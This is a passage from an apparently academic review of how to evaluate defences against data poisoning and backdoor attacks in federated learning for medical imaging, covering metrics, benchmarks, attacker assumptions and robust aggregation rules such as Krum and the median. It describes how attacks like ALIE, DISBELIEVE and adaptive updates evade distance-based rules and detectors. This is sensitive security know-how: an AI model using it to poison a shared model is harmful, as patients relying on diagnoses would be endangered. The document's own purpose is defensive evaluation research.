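
The success rate of a targeted attack should be calculated without images that already belong to the attacker's target class, because a correct diagnosis would otherwise count as a successful attack. An untargeted attack has no target class, so accuracy under attack has to be used instead.

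A model can have a low attack success rate and still classify ordinary images poorly. Krum is a rule that keeps only one client's update in each round, the one closest to its neighbours. When Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among clients who sent an update after every training step, Krum held the average success rate of seven targeted attacks to 9.4%, compared with 62.0% for plain averaging. But the model trained with Krum classified only 44.6% of ordinary images correctly, against 55.0% with plain averaging. With ten classes, random guessing would choose the attacker's class 10% of the time, so a success rate of 9.4% does not by itself show that the model has learned anything.

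Combining the two figures in one score may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues divide accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack, then add one minus the attack success rate, so a perfect defence scores 2. If the denominator is the defended model's own clean accuracy, a defence with 45% accuracy both with and without an attack, and a 9% attack success rate, scores 1.91, which is higher than the roughly 1.75 reached by the best defences in their tests.

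The opposite combination, an accurate model with a working backdoor, is also common. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared defences in federations with and without a central server. With a server, every defence kept accuracy at 94% or above, but attack success rates ranged from about 16% to 84%. FLAME was at the low end of that range, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result but not with Dao and colleagues'.

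In one family of attacks, the attacker optimises the trigger against the current shared model instead of choosing a fixed mark. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers succeeded on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the poisoning began. No rule for screening updates could have prevented that part of the success rate, because it is evasion. An evaluator should therefore apply the same trigger to a model that nobody attacked and report both rates.

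The success rate also changes from round to round. Dao and colleagues report its mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack, its peak, and its lifespan, meaning how many rounds it stays above 50% after the attack ends. Against one defence that reverses suspicious parameter changes, a simple backdoor had a mean of 11.3% but a peak of 100%. Whether the defence worked depends on which round's model the hospitals would install.

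### Detecting hostile clients

Some defences try to identify hostile clients and exclude their updates. Precision is the share of excluded clients who really were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile clients whom the defence excluded. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision, recall and F1 all count clients, but some clients are more valuable to the model than others. Suppose that one of the middle-sized clients among the six in Fed-ISIC2019 is hostile, and a filter excludes it along with one honest client. Recall is 100%, precision is 50% and F1 is 67%, whichever honest client is excluded. However, the model loses 1.9% of the training images if the honest client is the smallest and 53.4% if it is the largest.

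A defence can also detect most hostile updates and still fail to stop an attack. Dao and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and gave it the exact number of hostile updates in each round. It excluded that many updates, so its precision and recall were equal, at about 82% to 85% against every attack. This reduced the attack success rate to 12.2% for a simple fixed trigger. For an optimised trigger called IBA, the rate was 100%, although precision and recall were both 81.8%. Nearly a fifth of the hostile updates still reached the model, and the optimised trigger needed little poisoning to work.

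Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, caught every hostile update in an attack that spread the trigger over several clients, and the attack success rate fell to 2.1%. Its precision was 13.7%, so it discarded about six honest updates for each hostile one. A federation of six hospitals can't replace those honest updates as a federation of phones can, so evaluators would have to measure diagnostic performance for each hospital and disease to see how the exclusions affected it.

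In rounds without an attacker, recall is undefined and precision can only be zero. For these rounds, Dao and colleagues use the false positive rate, which is the share of honest updates that the defence excludes. This may be the most informative detection metric for a medical federation, since most rounds will probably contain no attack.

### The attacker's strength and knowledge

Tests of poisoning mostly use a few basic attacks. Label flipping (training on wrong labels), sign flipping (reversing the update) and random noise need little computation and no information about other clients. An update hidden within the normal spread of honest ones does less damage in each round but is harder for the server to detect.

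Khan and colleagues call the simple attacks "naive" and criticise about 40% of the papers they reviewed for relying on them. Zhang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this criticism. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across all their defences fell from 71.2% to 50.3% under noise and 54.2% under sign flipping, but only to 70.1% under ALIE, a well-known hidden attack. This is partly because the average includes several defences that offer little protection against large disturbances. ALIE's strength also comes from a formula, and Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting value was too small for CIFAR-10. The order reversed on unevenly divided digit data with an update after every training step, where accuracy was 31.6% under ALIE and 66.2% under noise.

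There is thus no single strongest attack. Each attack's strength needs tuning for the dataset, just as a defence does. The worst result for each defence matters more than the average, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best.

The share of hostile clients also matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of hostile clients from 5 to 24 out of 50 on MNIST, accuracy with Krum fell by about 35%, while with two other defences it fell by only about 1%. An attack can look harmless when the share is much smaller. In a language task with more than 300,000 users, Khan and colleagues found that an attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of the clients were hostile.

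That result is not reassuring for a federation of six hospitals, where a single hostile participant is already far above 2%. A test on such a federation should make each hospital the attacker in turn, because their shares of the data differ so much. Averaging the six results would hide the worst case, which the consortium most needs to know about.

The benchmarks make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In most of their experiments, Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's rule and every honest update. Bouchiha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule and its settings but sees only the updates of neighbouring clients, and Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the rule or the honest clients. A hospital would probably know the rule, because consortium members have to agree on how they train. It may also learn more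 about honest updates than a phone could. Under plain averaging with known data shares, a hospital can subtract its own contribution from the change in the shared model. With two hospitals, this reveals the other's update exactly, and with six it reveals the weighted sum of the other five.

### When the attack happens

Dao and colleagues tested the same fixed trigger in two ways on CIFAR-10. In the first, a tenth of the clients were hostile and attacked whenever the server selected them, over a period of 300 rounds. In the second, they attacked in only one round and enlarged their updates so as to replace the shared model. The attack success rates were as follows:

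| Defence | Repeated attack | Single enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Norm clipping (limits the size of each update) | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Researchers who tested only the repeated attack would recommend Krum and reject the trimmed mean, while those who tested only the single attack would do the reverse. Enlarged updates are easy to trim or clip, but Dao and colleagues point out that they also lie close to one another, so Krum, which selects an update with near neighbours, may choose one.

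Hospitals usually take part in every round, so the repeated attack is the more natural starting point for a medical test. Regular participation also affects how far one of Dao and colleagues' criticisms of earlier work applies to hospitals. They found that an attack in which each hostile client plants a different piece of the trigger was weak when the server selected clients at random, and that the original experiments had assumed hostile clients always took part together. That is a strong assumption for phones, but two corrupted hospitals in a small consortium would meet it by taking part in every round.

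### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence being tested. FLDetector, for example, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and treats clients as suspicious when their updates differ greatly from its predictions. Khan and colleagues found that it identified every hostile client with no false alarms on slightly noisy versions of the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They then designed hostile updates that stay close to the detector's predictions.

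After the attack adapted, FLDetector caught every hostile client in only two of 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and attacker share. In one MNIST test, with a fifth of the clients hostile, it excluded 45% of the honest clients and none of the hostile ones. This was worse than having no detector, because it raised the attackers' share of the remaining clients. FLDetector also missed every hostile client on the handwriting dataset, but it had done so before the attack adapted, so that failure was due to the data rather than the adaptation.

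*DISBELIEVE*, by Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues (2023), is an early example of the same approach in medical imaging. They observed that many robust rules judge an update by its distance from the others, so they designed hostile updates that stay close to honest ones while doing as much damage as possible. The attack substantially reduced the performance of models protected by such rules on three public medical image datasets. Because it exploits a weakness of distance-based rules, a newer defence that judges updates in another way needs its own adaptive attack.

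Adaptive testing is hard to standardise because somebody has to study each new defence and try to break it, whereas a benchmark can supply a fixed list of attacks. The people best placed to do this are often the defence's designers, who have an incentive not to break it. If a defence survives an adaptive attack, that shows only that it withstood that attempt. The result is stronger evidence if the paper describes what the attackers knew, what they tried and how long they worked on it, and stronger still if an independent group did the work.

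### Synthetic and natural splits

In a synthetic split, researchers divide one dataset among simulated clients. The most common method draws random shares for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the mix of classes is. A small $\alpha$ can give one client mostly moles and another mostly melanomas. Zhang et al., Dao et al. and Bouchiha et al. all use $\alpha = 0.5$. About half of the papers reviewed by Khan et al. used evenly divided data, which makes attacks easier to resist.

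When data is divided unevenly among clients, malicious updates can deviate further without standing out. One attack in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark chooses updates that are no further from the honest updates than the honest updates are from each other. On evenly divided MNIST, where clients sent an update after every training step, average accuracy under this attack was 87.9%. On unevenly divided MNIST, it was 26.0%. Without an attack, accuracy was 96.9% and 93.7% respectively, so the uneven split did little harm by itself.

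Describing a split as "uneven" isn't enough for someone else to reproduce it. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet method with another common method, which produces clients of nearly equal size and groups of clients with almost identical data. At the most uneven setting of each, the trimmed mean had similar accuracy on pictures of clothing without an attack (86% with the Dirichlet method and 84% with the other). Under the same attack, its accuracy was 59% with the Dirichlet method and 75% with the other.

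Both methods vary only how many images of each class a client has. Two real hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses would still differ in scanners, staining and labelling habits. Zhang and colleagues note that current defences mainly address differences in classes and quantities, while those in image features and quality remain underexplored. A natural split contains all of these differences.

Natural splits have disadvantages too. Each has only one degree of heterogeneity and a fixed, usually small number of clients, and it is hard to tell which difference between the hospitals caused a defence to fail. In a federation of two, one hostile client leaves no honest majority, so any rule that depends on one cannot work. Synthetic splits let a researcher change one factor while holding the others constant. A convincing evaluation would therefore use synthetic splits to find out why a defence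 fails and a natural split to find out whether it fails in a plausible federation.

### Medical benchmarks without attackers

FLamby, a 2022 collection of federated healthcare datasets, is the obvious source of natural splits. Its seven datasets cover skin lesions, lymph-node slides, brain, kidney and lung scans, breast-cancer survival and heart disease. Only the skin-lesion and lymph-node datasets are for image classification, and the lymph-node slides come from just two hospitals. This leaves Fed-ISIC2019, the skin-lesion dataset, as the main choice for testing defences. One of its clients holds more than half of the images, and conclusions that rest on this dataset alone may depend on such peculiarities.

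MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images, is a popular alternative for simulations. Researchers usually divide the images among artificial clients that do not correspond to real hospitals. Small images may make some attacks look weaker than they are. Dao and colleagues found that an optimised trigger that succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10 peaked at about 80% success on small grey handwriting images and later fell to 60%. They attribute this to the limited room for designing a trigger in such images. The same could happen with small grey X-rays, although nobody seems to have tested this.

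The largest recent medical benchmark is MobenFL, a comparison of 20 algorithms by Mao and colleagues. Its datasets cover 12 organs, and it has separate tests for differences in disease, device and type of image, which most work on poisoning leaves out. However, its stated criteria do not include resistance to poisoning, and its privacy tests are no substitute. Seven of the 20 algorithms are aggregation strategies, but none is a standard robust rule such as Krum or the median.

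| Benchmark | Data | Division among clients | Poisoning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLamby | Seven healthcare datasets | Real hospitals or regions | None listed |
| MobenFL (Mao and colleagues) | 22 medical image datasets | Even and uneven | None listed |
| FLPoison (Zhang and colleagues) | Digits and photographs | Synthetic | 15 |
| BackFed (Dao and colleagues) | Photographs, handwriting and text | Synthetic, or by writer or user | 14, all backdoors |
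| BackDFL (Bouchiha and colleagues) | Digits, photographs, traffic signs and others | Mostly synthetic | 6 backdoors and 5 untargeted |

None of these benchmarks combines real hospital splits with attacks. Malkani's experiments do, and they use leave-out controls to separate the harm done by an attacking hospital from the effect of losing its data.

### What carries over to medical images

Defence rankings and accuracy figures from tests on digits and photographs are poor guides to how defences will perform on a medical classifier. Khan and colleagues found that, under the same kind of attack and with a fifth of the clients hostile, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MNIST and as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Around 30% of the papers they reviewed relied on MNIST alone. If moving from digits to photographs makes that much difference, moving to skin lesions, where the classes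 look more alike and some have few examples, could easily change the ranking again.

The training method can also exaggerate the danger of an attack. About 40% of the reviewed papers used FedSGD, in which clients send an update after each training step, although most medical applications use FedAvg. One published test on MNIST needed 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, and an attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced accuracy to 96%. A slower algorithm gives the attacker more rounds to do damage, so papers that use FedSGD may overstate the danger to hospitals that train with FedAvg.

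The mechanisms are more likely to transfer to medical data, because neither the closeness of enlarged updates to one another nor the benefit hidden updates get from disagreement among honest clients depends on what the images show. The measurement problems transfer too, since they follow from how the measures work. A medical researcher can reasonably use the general benchmarks to list ways a defence might fail, but then has to test how badly it fails on medical data.

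### Requirements for a fair test

Each method in a comparison, including plain averaging, should get the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings. The general benchmarks mostly keep the settings from the original papers, which is understandable with thousands of runs but can favour a defence whose designers used the same dataset. One defence in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FoolsGold, produced errors on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the data. Khan and colleagues could not reproduce one method's published accuracy until they raised the learning rate tenfold. Hospitals won't know the attack in advance, so the settings should not be tuned on the attack used in the test. Hospitals also won't know how many clients are hostile, so defences that need this number should also be tested with a wrong one.

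Researchers need separate images for choosing settings and for the final test. Khan and colleagues split each client's data 10:1:1 into training, validation and test images, choose the settings on the pooled validation images and report accuracy on the test images. If researchers choose settings on the test images, they select whichever run was luckiest on those images. Attacks also need separate data for poisoning and for measuring success. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for one backdoor attack used the same dataset for both, and that the code for another allowed pixel values that no real image could contain. When they corrected the pixel values, that attack became much weaker.

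Training also depends on chance, through the initial parameters and the order of the images. Researchers control these with a number called a seed, and a comparison should repeat each run with several seeds, using the same ones for every defence. Suppose two defences differ by 2 points of balanced accuracy on average over five seeds, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval is then

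$$2 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx -0.5 \text{ to } 4.5$$

so the data are compatible with no difference at all. More seeds would narrow this interval, but they would not make up for a test set with nine cases of a disease, because every run uses the same nine.

Duplicate images are a particular problem in medicine. A clinic may photograph the same lesion several times, and a random split can put one photograph in the training set and another in the test set. The model can then recognise the lesion instead of diagnosing it, which inflates clean accuracy. Under label flipping, a hostile client may hold a mislabelled copy of a test lesion, which makes the attack look stronger than it would on new patients. Splitting the data by patient prevents both problems if the records identify patients consistently. Patients who visit two hospitals are harder to find, so evaluators of a simulated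 federation should also search for near-identical images across all clients.

Finally, every table should include the undefended model, with and without the attack, so that readers can see whether a defence does better or worse than plain averaging. In Dao and colleagues' repeated attack on CIFAR-10, four of seven robust rules had a higher attack success rate than plain averaging. The settings may explain some of this. The backdoor grew more slowly under plain averaging than under the trimmed mean but lasted much longer afterwards (263 rounds compared with 20), and they show that a low learning rate at the server produces the same pattern.

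Comparing a defence with other simple alternatives can be just as revealing. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model by estimating the updates that honest clients would have sent, so those clients do less training. In one test by Khan and colleagues, it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80% for the same amount of communication.

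## Robust aggregation rules and the conditions they need

Robust aggregation replaces the average of the hospitals' updates with a rule that limits how far any one update can move the result. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 as their changes to one parameter, and a hostile hospital sends −10. The mean of the honest values is 1.03, but the mean of all four is −1.725, so averaging moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

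An attacker who knows the other values can set the mean to any value. For example, the hostile hospital can make it −3 by sending −15.1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same attack works against any weighted sum that gives every client some weight, so reweighting the hospitals can't make averaging safe.

### Median and trimmed mean

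The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. If $\Delta_k[j]$ is the change that hospital $k$ proposes for parameter $j$, and there are $K$ hospitals, the server computes

$$g[j] = \operatorname{median}\{\Delta_1[j], \dots, \Delta_K[j]\}$$

With an even number of hospitals, the median is the average of the two middle values, which is 0.95 in the example. It would still be 0.95 if the attacker sent −10 million instead of −10. A very large positive value would raise the median to 1.1, so this attacker can only move the result between 0.95 and 1.1.

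The trimmed mean discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter, where $f$ is the number of attackers that the server assumes, and averages the rest. With the values sorted from $\Delta_{(1)}[j]$ to $\Delta_{(K)}[j]$,

$$g[j] = \frac{1}{K-2f} \sum_{i=f+1}^{K-f} \Delta_{(i)}[j]$$

For $f = 1$, the server removes −10 and 1.2 and averages 0.9 and 1.0, which again gives 0.95. The two rules always agree when there are four hospitals and one assumed attacker, because trimming one value at each end leaves the two middle values. They also agree with six hospitals and two assumed attackers, so testing both rules in either federation gives no more information than testing one.

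Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed the median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). With the median, the server doesn't need to guess the number of attackers. The trimmed mean gives protection only if the server trims at least as many values at each end as there are attackers, but trimming too many discards useful information. With six hospitals and one assumed attacker, the trimmed mean still averages four values for each parameter, while the median averages only the middle two.

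### Krum and Multi-Krum

The median and trimmed mean can combine values from different hospitals into an update that none of them sent. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one hospital's complete update instead.

Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers can defeat the simple rule of selecting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker sends an update so extreme that it drags the centre of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends an update at that new centre, which the server then selects.

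Krum avoids the problem by ignoring distant updates. For each hospital $k$, the server finds the set $\mathcal{N}_k$ of the $K-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_k$ and calculates a score:

$$s(k) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

Krum uses the update with the lowest score. It needs at least five hospitals, so suppose a fifth, honest hospital joins the example and sends 0.8. Each score is now the sum of the squared distances to the two nearest updates. The update of 0.9 scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the updates of 0.8 and 1.0 score 0.05, and 1.2 scores 0.13. The hostile update scores more than 235. Krum therefore returns 0.9 and discards the updates from the other three honest hospitals in that round.

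Multi-Krum discards fewer updates than Krum because it averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Malkani sets $m = K - f$, so in this example Multi-Krum averages all four honest values and gets 0.975.

The theory of Multi-Krum took longer to develop. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, but the proof requires $K - m > 2f + 2$. With one attacker, averaging even two updates would require at least seven hospitals, and $m = K - f$ never satisfies the condition. They left open whether the faster version, which calculates the scores only once, is robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with bounds never worse than Krum's. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging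 of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slightly modified version.

### Bulyan

Krum measures the distance between whole updates, so in models with many parameters it can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each. The distance between them is $\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.001^2} = 1$. A hostile update could match an honest one in every parameter except one and differ by 1 there. The distance between those two would also be 1, even though the difference in that parameter is a thousand times larger than between the honest updates.

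El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, built an attack that exploits this weakness and proposed Bulyan as a defence. The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $K - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $K - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. With seven hospitals, one of them an attacker, the server selects five updates and averages three values per parameter. An extreme value in one parameter may survive the first step, but the second should remove it.

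### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$g = \arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \lVert z - \Delta_k \rVert$$

Here $p_k$ is hospital $k$'s weight, which is $1/K$ if all hospitals count equally. The ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so more distant updates pull on it harder. The strength of an update's pull on the geometric median does not depend on distance. With a single parameter, the rule reduces to the ordinary median, and any value between 0.9 and 1.0 is a solution in the four-hospital example.

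There is no simple formula for the solution when updates have many parameters, so the server approximates it with the Weiszfeld algorithm. It starts from a guess $v$ and repeatedly takes a weighted average in which distant updates count less:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_k \beta_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k \beta_k}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{p_k}{\max(\epsilon, \lVert v - \Delta_k \rVert)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Starting from the mean of −1.725, the first three steps give −0.07, 0.63 and 0.87. *FedSECA* (2024) stops after three steps in its experiments, when the attacker in this example would still have some influence.

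Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, chose this rule partly for privacy. Each step is a weighted average, which a server can compute while encryption hides the individual updates. This takes about three times as much communication as FedAvg. Pillutla and colleagues assume that hostile hospitals may send any update but will follow the encrypted averaging procedure correctly. They note that no rule built only from such encrypted averages can withstand clients that also cheat during the averaging.

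### Centred clipping

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull the result. The server starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's combined update, and shortens any difference from $v$ that is longer than a radius $\tau$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k (\Delta_k - v) \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

The server can repeat this step several times. Suppose $v = 0.8$, the clipping radius is $\tau = 0.5$ and all four hospitals have equal weight. The honest differences from $v$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are unchanged, while the hostile difference of −10.8 is clipped to −0.5. The average is 0.05, so $v$ moves to 0.85. With more repetitions, $v$ approaches 0.87, which is 0.17 below the honest mean, however extreme the hostile update is. With a radius of 20, the server would clip nothing and return the mean of all four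 updates, −1.725.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) combines clipping with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. This smooths out random variation between batches of images that could otherwise hide an attack, but not lasting differences between hospitals, such as a different scanner. The paper reports that accuracy was very stable with clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but hospitals should not assume that any radius will work, since Malkani's selection procedure chose 0.03 for heart-disease records and 1 for skin lesions.

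### How many hospitals each rule needs

The table gives the smallest federation in which each rule can tolerate one or two attackers, assuming all hospitals count equally. For centred clipping, it uses Malkani's requirement of an honest majority.

| Rule | Condition | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median, centred clipping | $K \ge 2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
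| Krum, Multi-Krum (scores calculated once) | $K \ge 2f+3$ | 5 | 7 |
| Bulyan | $K \ge 4f+3$ | 7 | 11 |

Krum's condition comes from its proof, which requires every update to have at least one honest neighbour. Each update has $K-f-2$ neighbours, and up to $f$ of them may be hostile. This leaves at least $K-2f-2$ honest neighbours, so the condition is $K-2f-2 \geq 1$.

With four hospitals, neither Krum nor Bulyan can tolerate even one attacker. With six, Krum can tolerate one, but Bulyan still cannot tolerate any. FLamby's federations have at most six clients, so none is large enough for Bulyan.

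These limits apply to the original versions. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a form of Krum that discards only the $f$ most distant updates when it scores each hospital, and proves a guarantee whenever fewer than half of the hospitals are hostile. That lowers the minimum for one attacker from five hospitals to three. A paper that uses "Krum" with four hospitals may be using either this version or the original outside its guarantee, so readers need the exact formula.

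The conditions also depend on the true number of attackers, which nobody knows. A six-hospital federation that runs Krum with $f = 1$ loses Krum's guarantee if two hospitals are hostile. Weighting hospitals by their share of the data also changes the conditions, because a hospital with more than half the total weight determines the weighted median by itself.

### What a guarantee promises

Krum's guarantee concerns the direction in which the model moves. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $F$ the update that Krum selects. Blanchard and colleagues require that, on average,

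$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\varphi)\lVert g \rVert^2 > 0$$

where $\varphi$ is an angle below 90 degrees. This means that the selected update points, on average, in roughly the right direction. They also limit how large and variable it can be.

The proof assumes that honest clients draw their data independently from the same source and that their gradients do not vary too much. If $\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, the condition is

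$$\eta(K,f)\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

where $\eta$ is a factor that depends on the number of clients and attackers. With six hospitals and one attacker, their formula gives $\eta \approx 4.1$, so honest gradients can typically be off by at most 24% of the true gradient's length. Larger batches of images reduce $\sigma$. But the true gradient shrinks as the model improves, and at some point the condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore promise only that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", and they acknowledge that attackers can exploit the remaining noise there.

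Yin and colleagues bound the error in the final parameters. If each of $K$ hospitals has $N$ images and a share $\alpha$ of the hospitals is hostile, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{KN}}$$

for losses with a single well-defined minimum, leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The median has an additional term of $1/N$. They prove that no method can improve on the two terms shown, so some loss from an attack is unavoidable, though it shrinks as hospitals collect more images.

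These guarantees depend heavily on the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median applies only if there are more than about four times as many clients as parameters, and the logarithmic factor normally raises this minimum further. A model with ten parameters would need over 40 hospitals. Malkani's skin-lesion classifier adjusts about 10,000 parameters, so it would need over 40,000 hospitals. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the errors of both rules must grow with the square root of the number of parameters. The rules may still work well with six hospitals, but these theorems are weak evidence that they will.

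The geometric median has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Pillutla and colleagues use a classical result that the exact geometric median lies no further from any chosen point than

$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}$$

times the distance of the furthest honest update from that point. With equal weights, the factor is 2.5 for one attacker among six hospitals and 4 for two. It grows without limit as the hostile share approaches one half. This holds for a single round even if the hospitals' data differ. However, their proof that training as a whole converges assumes identical data across clients and a simpler kind of model than a neural network.

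None of these guarantees covers diagnostic accuracy. In a flat region, small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the average loss much. The rarest class in Fed-ISIC2019 makes up about 1% of the images and contributes correspondingly little to that average, so the model could still miss most cases of that disease. El Mhamdi and colleagues make the related point that "convergence is not enough", because an attacker can influence which of many possible end points training reaches. The guarantees also do not rule out a backdoor or cover evasion.

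The theorems also mostly assume that each client sends a single gradient, but a hospital using FedAvg trains for many steps before it sends an update. Krum's proof requires each honest update to be a random sample of the gradient at the starting model, and an update from many training steps does not meet that condition.

### Why differences between hospitals weaken the guarantees

Suppose the three honest hospitals in the first example send −0.5, 1.0 and 2.6 instead of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. Their mean is still 1.03, but a single attacker can now move the median anywhere from 0.25 to 1.8. That range is about ten times as wide as before, and the attacker can reach either end without sending a value that looks much more unusual than the honest ones.

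With centred clipping, more varied honest updates require a larger clipping radius to leave them intact, which gives an attacker more influence. With the original values and an attacker who pulls downwards, a radius of 0.25 is just large enough to leave every honest update intact once the calculation has settled, and the attacker can then shift the result by about 0.08. With the more varied values, the radius has to be 2.35, and the attacker can shift the result by 0.78. A smaller radius would restrict the attacker, but it would also clip the update of 2.6, which the shared model may need if the hospital that sent it sees most of the patients with a rare cancer.

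The guarantees weaken for the same reason. For the modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the squared distance between the selected update and the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that mean, where

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$$

With four hospitals and one attacker, $\kappa = 9$. The selected value is guaranteed to lie within 0.37 of the honest mean in the original example, but only within 3.8 when the honest values are −0.5, 1.0 and 2.6. The second guarantee is valid but useless, because it allows the parameter to move far in the wrong direction.

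Yin and colleagues' analysis assumes that all hospitals' data come from the same source, so larger datasets make the honest gradients more alike and reduce the damage attackers can do. If two hospitals have different scanners or patients, their gradients will still differ after each collects a million images. Malkani cites theoretical work showing that when clients' data differ, the share of attackers a rule can tolerate falls well below one half.

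Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are distributed among clients as a possible cause of Byzantine failures. That makes sense in a data centre, where an engineer can reshuffle the data. In a medical federation, a cancer referral centre could count as faulty by this definition because its patients are sicker.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose reducing the differences between clients' updates before applying a robust rule. In each round, the server randomly divides the clients into buckets of $s$ clients, averages the updates within each bucket, and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. In their example, each client holds either +1 or −1. A bucket with one of each averages zero, which is close to the true mean that the median would otherwise miss. On average, bucketing divides the squared spread of honest updates by about $s$. It adds almost no computation,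 and Karimireddy and colleagues describe their work as the first to guarantee convergence under realistic assumptions when clients' data differ.

Bucketing lets a hostile client contaminate its whole bucket. If six hospitals are grouped in pairs, one attacker spoils one of three buckets, so the hostile share rises from a sixth of the hospitals to a third of the buckets. The median can still tolerate this, but the server loses most of the benefit of the honest hospital in the attacker's bucket. Two attackers could spoil two of the three buckets and control the median.

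When $K$ hospitals are grouped into buckets of $s$, the number of buckets must be more than twice the number of attackers $f$, so $K/s > 2f$. With buckets of two, this means more than four hospitals for one attacker and more than eight for two. The original Krum needs five buckets to tolerate one attacker, or ten hospitals in pairs. Small medical federations, where a single unusual hospital can matter most, are therefore the least able to use bucketing.

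*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing because random groups may contain similar clients, so bucketing may not reduce the spread in a given round. It proposes replacing each update with the average of its $K-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself, before applying the robust rule. This does not require additional hospitals. With honest values of −0.5, 1.0 and 2.6 and a hostile value of −10, mixing followed by the median gives 1.03, exactly the honest mean. But if the attacker sends −2, which is closer to the honest values, the result is 0.27, barely better than the 0.25 from the median alone.

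### Whether hospitals need new rules

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that the median and trimmed mean are enough if the server prepares the updates first. They say many newer rules either remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks or need the server to hold a clean dataset, which may be unavailable and can raise privacy concerns.

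Their method, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates to the real ones. The server records the largest and smallest value of each parameter, which gives two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$. It then scores each client by the distance to the nearer extreme:

$$s_k = \min\{\lVert \Delta_k - g_{\max} \rVert, \lVert \Delta_k - g_{\min} \rVert\}$$

The server selects the client with the highest score, adds several copies of its update, and applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set. Fang and colleagues argue that the enlarged set varies less, which makes outliers easier to remove. They report better results than existing methods in tests with six datasets and 12 attacks. They also prove convergence under certain assumptions.

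Adding copies of a central update reduces the variation in a set without bringing the hospitals' original updates any closer together. It also gives one hospital extra weight, as in the copying attack that Karimireddy and colleagues describe.

This could go wrong if, for example, the honest hospitals again send −0.5, 1.0 and 2.6, and the attacker sends −4. The extremes are −4 and 2.6, so −0.5 gets the highest score. If the server adds two copies of −0.5, the median falls from 0.25 to −0.5. An attacker who knows the rule and the other updates, as Fang and colleagues assume, could calculate this in advance. Real updates have many parameters and the score combines all of them, so the example does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

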